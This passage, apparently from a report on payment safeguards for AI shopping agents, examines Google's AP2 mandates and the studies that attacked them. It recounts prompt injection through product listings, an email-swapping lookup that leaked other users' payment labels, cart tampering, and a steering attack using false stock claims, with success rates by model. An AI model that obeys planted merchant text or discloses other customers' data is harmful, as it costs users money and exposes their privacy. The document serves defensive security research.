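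Chen and colleagues' measure can't detect the problem either, because it counts each reviewer as a full participant regardless of how independent or careful the reviewer is. Model review therefore raises Gemini CLI's average from 1.86 to 2.84.

An approving agent would be more useful if it worked from different evidence than the proposing agent. The shop could give it only the order number and the amount, and let it fetch the delivery record directly from the courier. The seller's note could then affect the proposal but not the approval. This rule is simple enough, though, that ordinary code could compare the courier's record with the refund instead.

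### When a person gives the approval

A person doesn't follow hidden instructions the way a language model might, so human approval can be an independent check. But the person may approve a transaction without checking it, or the software may then do something other than what the person approved.

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a failure that can happen without any AI. Two employees approve a batch of payments on a screen, but the file sent to the bank contains something different. Blackburn and colleagues, who work for the authorization software vendor ChainIT, don't measure how often this happens.

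Jing's experiment did measure a closely related failure. An early version of the gate verified the description of an action but not the contents of the file that would run, so an attacker could get a harmless file approved and then replace it before the executor ran it. Jing tried seven variants of this attack, and two of them deleted a decoy file. Once the gate and the executor both checked the file's contents, none of the seven ran. In the wider benchmark, which included 31 cases of such tampering, the executor's check raised the share that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

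The system also let some approvals be reused at first, blocking only 77.8% of attempts. After Jing made each approval valid for a single use, the system blocked every attempt to reuse one.

ChainIT's design applies both remedies to payments. Its software computes a fingerprint from the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and other details, and ties the approval to that fingerprint. This extends the European rule about amount and payee to more of the payment's details. If an employee approves a $50 refund to Ana's card and someone changes the amount to $500, the fingerprint no longer matches. The component that sends the payment also has to use up a short-lived credential, so a second attempt with the same approval fails.

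However, a matching fingerprint shows only that the payment service received what the approver's device signed. The approver can't read a fingerprint, so an attacker who controls the page could display $50 while the device signs a request for $500, and every later check would pass. Software the attacker doesn't control, such as the bank's own app on a separate phone, therefore has to display the payee and amount, reading them from the request it is about to sign.

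An accurate screen doesn't help someone who approves out of habit. Chen and colleagues, citing Anthropic, note that people accept most permission prompts from agents, but they give no figure. A high acceptance rate is also weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a careful approver accepts 99.9% of requests and a careless one accepts 100%.

The shop could test whether approvers check requests carefully by occasionally sending them false ones, with payment disabled, and counting how many they reject. If an approver approves 8 of 20 false requests, the second signature is often a formality. The shop should also calculate its worst possible loss assuming the approver always agrees, as Jing did, because only the fixed limits would then restrict the loss.

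Asking less often may help people pay attention. By default, Gemini CLI requires the user's confirmation for 473 of the 552 outcomes it can achieve, and a person who sees that many prompts has good reason to stop reading them. Blackburn and colleagues propose letting an agent act alone within limits a person has set, and having it ask for approval when a payment involves a new payee, a changed account, a larger amount or an irreversible method. At Ana's shop, a $50 refund to the original card could go through automatically, while an employee would see the rare request to send money somewhere new. If the employee doesn't answer, the request should expire unpaid, as in Jing's gate.

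## Do signed payment authorizations limit a shopping agent?

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers purchases by shopping agents, which search for products, fill a cart and pay. It is based on mandates, which are signed records of what a customer authorized. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards, continues standards work on it.

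How much a signed payment mandate limits an agent depends on its terms. If Ana signs a mandate for one pair of shoes at $90 from a named shop, the agent can spend $90 on those shoes. Her signature would be just as valid on a mandate with no price and no shop, which would let the agent spend whatever her card allows.

### Five roles and two mandates

The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, divides a purchase among five roles:

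| Role | Job | May a language model handle its communication? |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping agent | Finds products, builds the cart and makes the purchase | Yes, normally |
| Merchant | Supplies the checkout, which lists the items and prices | Yes |
| Credential provider | Gives the agent a way to pay that works only for this purchase | Yes |
| Merchant payment processor | Processes the payment for the merchant | Yes |
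| Trusted surface | Shows the user what she is about to authorize and gets her consent | No |

Ordinary code has to verify the mandates in every role, even if a language model does the rest of the work. One company may play several or all of the five roles, in which case its signatures would be weak evidence that independent parties had agreed.

The agent needs two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what Ana is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the amount, payee and payment method, and goes to the credential provider and payment processor. Each mandate has a closed form, which authorizes one finished checkout, and an open form, which contains conditions that a later checkout must meet.

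Earlier descriptions of AP2 list an intent mandate, a cart mandate and a payment mandate. The intent mandate roughly corresponds to today's open mandates, and the cart mandate to the closed checkout mandate. The payment mandate has kept its name.

### One purchase, signature by signature

Suppose Ana asks an agent for running shoes and stays at her screen until it has finished. The sample flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* would go like this:

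1. The agent searches a merchant's catalogue and puts a $90 pair of shoes in the cart. The merchant signs the checkout.
2. The agent asks the credential provider which payment methods Ana has, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts the two closed mandates. Both contain a fingerprint of the signed checkout, so neither works for a different one.
4. The trusted surface displays the mandates. Ana approves them with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs them.
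5. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent gives the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the checkout it signed and asks its payment processor to collect $90.
7. The processor verifies that the payment mandate matches the checkout. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

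| Signature | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offered these items at this price | The product description was true |
| Ana's, on the mandates | Ana approved this checkout and payment, if the trusted surface displayed them accurately | The agent compared the products fairly |
| The merchant's and the processor's, on the receipts | Each accepted or rejected the mandate it received | Ana got what she wanted |

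Ana can sign with her own key, but AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign after she consents. In that case, the signature proves only that the company vouches for her consent.

### When Ana isn't there

Ana could instead ask the agent to buy the shoes once the price falls below $100, and then go to bed. First, the trusted surface shows her the open mandates, and she approves their conditions. The open mandates also contain the agent's public key, so an agent with a different key can't use them. When the agent finds a suitable pair, it signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant and the credential provider each receive the open and closed forms of their mandate and must refuse any purchase that breaks a condition. The agent's signature proves that the agent Ana authorized chose this checkout, but it doesn't prove that Ana would have chosen it.

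Ana can limit the merchants and items for the checkout, and the payees, amount, payment methods and date for the payment. She can also allow repeat payments within a total budget. The condition on items is strict. In one of AP2's examples, the order must contain one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one particular pair of socks. An order fails if it includes both pairs of shoes or omits the socks.

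If Ana lists one exact product, this check will reject any other product, whatever a merchant writes. But by then she has done most of the shopping herself. If she sets only a price limit, the agent can search for her, and merchants can influence what it picks.

A closed payment mandate must contain a payee, an amount and a payment method, but its expiry time is optional. For open mandates, the specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish the task. The documentation's example lasts one hour, but an agent waiting for a price to fall could need weeks, and it would hold its authority to pay the whole time.

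The specification also requires shopping agents not to present another open mandate until they have received a rejection of the previous one. This should stop an agent from making several purchases with one authorization. However, the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the parties that verify mandates also need to keep a record of which ones they have accepted.

### Why an empty list of conditions limits nothing

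A verifier goes through the conditions in an open mandate and refuses the purchase if any of them fails. If *C* is the set of conditions and *x* is the purchase, the verifier accepts *x* when:

*c*(*x*) is true for every *c* in *C*

If *C* contains no conditions, none can fail, so every purchase passes. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) note in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* that the tests in AP2's own software record this result.

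A mandate that leaves out the condition on merchants allows all of them, but if it includes the condition and names no merchants, every purchase fails. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate avoids allowing things by omission because it blocks any tool its policy doesn't mention. A trusted surface could similarly refuse to sign an open mandate that lacks an amount limit or a payee list.

In a security document quoted by Louck and colleagues, AP2's designers call preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and rely on these conditions to contain the damage. Of AP2's two sample shopping agents, the one for absent users fills in a payee list and an amount range, but the one for users who are present sets no conditions. Omitting them is defensible if Ana reads the final checkout carefully, because her review then limits the purchase. If she approves out of habit, nothing else in the mandate limits it.

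### The first published attacks

Debi, Zhu and Gupta showed in *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) that an attacker could mislead an AP2 agent without forging a signature. This appears to be the first published study of prompt injection against AP2. They built a shopping system from four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it ranked the products sensibly. After they planted an instruction in one product's description, it ranked that product first in ten out of ten trials. In six of those, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request.

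In another test, a dishonest user tried to get other customers' data. The agent disclosed another user's data in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The study used a single shopping request and tested no defence. It did establish that the weakness lies in the step where the agent picks a product, before anyone signs for it.

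### Forty-eight threats, eight rated high

Version 0.2 added purchases in the user's absence and defences against replay, in which someone reuses an old authorization. In August 2026, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, listed 48 threats to this version and grouped them by what each one corrupts:

| What the threat corrupts | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 | A merchant's text leads the agent to draft conditions the user never wanted |
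| Signing authority | 9 | An attacker steals a signing key |
| Software and services that the parties trust | 13 | The agent connects to an impostor merchant |
| The state of the transaction | 9 | Someone uses one mandate twice |
| Accountability records | 7 | A marketplace hides which seller was responsible |

The threat ranking averages a conventional severity score and a score for how much AI agents add to the danger, each out of ten, then multiplies the average by 0.97 because the attacks existed only as demonstrations. A merchant's text that distorts a mandate, for example, scored (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97, or about 7.2. Eight threats reached 7, the threshold for a high rating, in at least one of five ways of deploying AP2.

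Eight independent raters applied the same rules to a sample of the threats and reproduced the original severity level in 111 of 120 ratings. This suggests that people can apply the rules consistently, but it can't show how often the attacks would happen. AP2 had no complete public deployment to examine, so Aviv and colleagues demonstrated all eight high-rated threats on their own test system.

One demonstration involves a user who wants a camera for at most $50 and leaves the agent to buy it. It goes wrong in stages:

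1. A component of the agent should warn the user if a draft mandate exceeds her request. An update to its written instructions has made it accept deviations that seem to have a good reason.
2. The merchant's catalogue supplies a reason, a claim that the purchase may need extra room in the authorization. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
3. The agent's software copies this range into the amount condition. Because it received no payee, it leaves the payee condition out.
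4. The trusted surface presents the $80 maximum as headroom. The user has received no warning, so she approves.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the agent signs.

Every signature is valid and $80 satisfies the amount condition. If the user later disputed the charge, the records could be used against her as evidence that she authorized up to $80.

Aviv and colleagues recommend that fixed code enforce the warning rule. They also want the trusted surface to display the exact maximum, state when there is no payee condition, and reject a maximum above the user's limit. To apply that last check, the trusted surface has to get the $50 limit from the user rather than the agent, perhaps through a box she fills in herself.

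Two other high-rated threats come from verifiers that rely on the wrong evidence. In AP2's sample software, the shopping agent writes the risk information that accompanies a payment, and nobody verifies its origin. A thief with a stolen card could run his own agent and falsely report that an identity check was completed, so the processor might skip the real one. A trusted source should sign this information instead.

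The other threat arises when a credential provider serves many shops but doesn't record which shop each payment token belongs to. One shop can then collect a token for another shop's customer. The provider can prevent this by checking that the caller's verified identity matches the token's owner.

### Three attacks through product descriptions

In September 2026, Louck and colleagues reported attacks on AP2's unmodified sample system, version 0.2. They assumed a dishonest merchant who controls the text of its own listings, and an honest user, shopping agent and credential provider. They used the sample agent for present users, which sets no conditions. The attacks corrupt different parts of a purchase:

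| Attack | What it corrupts | Model | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup attack | Whose payment details the agent requests | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Cart attack | The contents, prices or total of the cart | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| Steering attack | The choice between displayed products | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 66 of 90 (73.3%) |

The lookup attack works because the sample tool identifies the user by an email address that the model supplies. An attacker can change that address to select another user's data, as in the hotel trials by Baig and colleagues. The credential provider returns labels such as "Mastercard ending in 4242", not full card numbers, so the attack leaks personal data but is not yet a theft. The protocol's vendor accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, but the attack still worked when Louck and colleagues wrote their paper.

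The steering attack influences the agent's choice through a claim about stock, or about which product has replaced another, rather than through an instruction. Suppose Ana's agent finds the $90 shoes and a $140 pair that also meets her request. A false claim about the cheaper pair could lead the agent to buy the $140 pair. The signed cart would still correctly list a displayed product at its displayed price.

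The rates for the lookup and cart attacks come from the last of three rounds, and the researchers reworded the attacks between rounds. The lookup attack succeeded 32% of the time in the first round and 60% in the second, while the cart attack succeeded 14% and 34% of the time. The final rates therefore apply to an attacker who keeps revising the attack. The rates also can't be used to rank the attacks, because the researchers tested the steering attack on a different model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it succeeded only 23.3% of the time.

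More capable models were not reliably safer. Across 17 Google models, the steering attack's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was near the top of that range at 67.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 61.9% when its replies were complete. It had at first seemed immune because a length limit cut off its replies before they named a product. The rate for GPT-5.5 was 41.1%.

Claude Opus 5 was the most resistant model, at 1.2%. It declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, proposed a third option, or checked availability with the merchant. Checking would help if the listing contained an honest mistake, but a dishonest merchant could repeat the claim.

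How the claim reached the assistant also mattered. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant read the claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials with each of the two most effective wordings. It never did so in 12 trials with the claim removed from the page. The samples are small, but the contrast is too large to be chance. This suggests that filtering what users type does little to protect an agent from text it reads on web pages.

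A human shopper might also believe a false claim about stock, and the study did not compare agents with human shoppers. Ana would want her agent to notice a true claim, so ignoring merchants' text would not solve the problem. The agent needs evidence about stock from someone other than the seller.

### Checking the lookup, the cart and the price

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP. Its main checks compare each step of the purchase with what Ana authorized or what the merchant displayed, instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

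To stop the lookup attack, A-VIP removes the email argument. The agent sends its session number, a fingerprint of the cart and the name of the merchant. The credential provider works out the user from her login and returns an opaque token. When the merchant redeems the token, the provider checks that:

- nobody has used the token before
- the token hasn't expired
- the merchant is the one named in the token
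- the cart matches the fingerprint

A server that refused to look up other users would stop the leak too, as the researchers acknowledge, but the token also keeps a merchant from using another merchant's token or attaching its own to a different cart. An automated checker found no violation in a small model of the design with three users and three merchants, though it didn't examine the program itself. The old lookup must also be removed, because an agent that still has access to it can supply someone else's email address.

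To stop the cart attack, software records the identifier, price and currency of each product when the merchant displays it. It rejects a cart that contains an item the merchant didn't display, a different price, more units than Ana requested, or a total that isn't the sum of the lines. It also rejects a payee other than the merchant that displayed the product. With these rules and checks for reused or overlong mandates, the software rejected all seven kinds of corrupted cart. It can accept tax and shipping as separate lines if the merchant displayed them.

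The researchers report no false alarms from these rules, but they base this mainly on reasoning about the design. If a shop honestly raised a price after displaying it, the cart would fail the check until the shop displayed the new price, which seems an acceptable drawback.

The same rules rejected none of 68 carts that the steering attack produced. The rules worked as intended, because each cart matched the listing. Comparing a cart with the listing cannot reveal that the agent chose the wrong product.

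A-VIP therefore adds a rule that the software must ask Ana to confirm if she has set no budget and the chosen product costs more than the cheapest one that meets her request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, as it was almost certain to, because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. Of 24 legitimate purchases of a premium product, it interrupted the 16 whose requests had no budget and let through the 8 whose requests had one.

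Louck and colleagues conclude that setting a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. This is too optimistic if the budget is generous. Suppose Ana allows up to $150. If the budget counts as approval, the purchase of the $140 shoes goes through without her confirmation, and she pays $50 more than she needed to. If the budget is *B* and a suitable product is available at price *p*, a merchant can steer the agent into overspending by up to *B* − *p* without triggering a confirmation request. They also claim that purchases under a generous budget would still go to Ana for confirmation, but then honest premium purchases would too.

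The rule has other gaps. Something must determine which products meet Ana's request, and if the merchant stops listing the $90 shoes, there is nothing cheaper to compare. The rule also allows a bad product if it has the lowest price. Ana also has to read the question, and if it repeats the merchant's claim about the cheaper pair, she may believe it as readily as the agent did. A better question would show both products and their prices without the merchant's explanation.

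### What payee lists and amount ceilings stop

AP2's own conditions can stop several of these attacks if somebody fills them in. Louck and colleagues applied the payee and amount conditions to successful attacks on 27 models. The merchant's text in these tests made false factual claims about the transaction or the products:

| What the attack changed | Cases | Condition | Cases rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
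| The payee | 634 | Payee list | All |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | Ceiling at the requested price | All |
| The items, by adding one without raising the total | 597 | Ceiling at the requested price | None |
| The product, to a more expensive one | 567 | Tight ceiling | All |

The researchers applied the conditions to recorded results, so the table doesn't show how an agent would behave under those conditions. But the comparisons are simple arithmetic, and there is little reason to doubt them.

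The added items passed because the total didn't change. A-VIP's comparison with the listing catches them, and AP2's condition on items should too, since it fails when the checkout contains anything extra. The ceiling blocked the higher price, $401.35, only because it was set close to the correct price, and a $500 ceiling would have allowed it.

A single-use mandate with one permitted payee and a $100 ceiling limits Ana's loss to $100, paid to a shop she chose, though it doesn't guarantee that the shoes are worth that much. The limit holds whatever the agent reads, as long as the credential provider enforces it and Ana set the conditions herself. The mandate then works much like the bill-paying tool that could move at most $220.

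### Other payment schemes

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and released as open source in March 2026, produces proof of what a user authorized. Louck and colleagues classify it as support for disputes, which could help Ana recover her money but wouldn't prevent the purchase. They describe Coinbase's x402 as a parallel protocol for cryptocurrency payments. It can also work with AP2, whose samples include an x402 payment for a purchase made in the user's absence.

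AP2 is a useful baseline for judging signed payment authorization schemes, including the ACP checkout protocol. A closed AP2 payment mandate must contain the amount and the merchant, and may contain an expiry. The credential provider must verify the mandate before it releases a means of payment. A scheme that leaves the amount or the merchant open gives the agent more authority, however strong its signatures are. Requiring a short expiry gives an attacker less time to use an authorization.

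None of these fields would prevent the steering attack, which happens before payment. Louck and colleagues also tried it on two agent systems unrelated to AP2. The merchant's claim led the agent to choose the more expensive product in all 30 trials on Fetch.ai's uAgents and in 29 of 30 on the CoralOS marketplace. Without the claim, neither system chose that product in any of its 30 trials.
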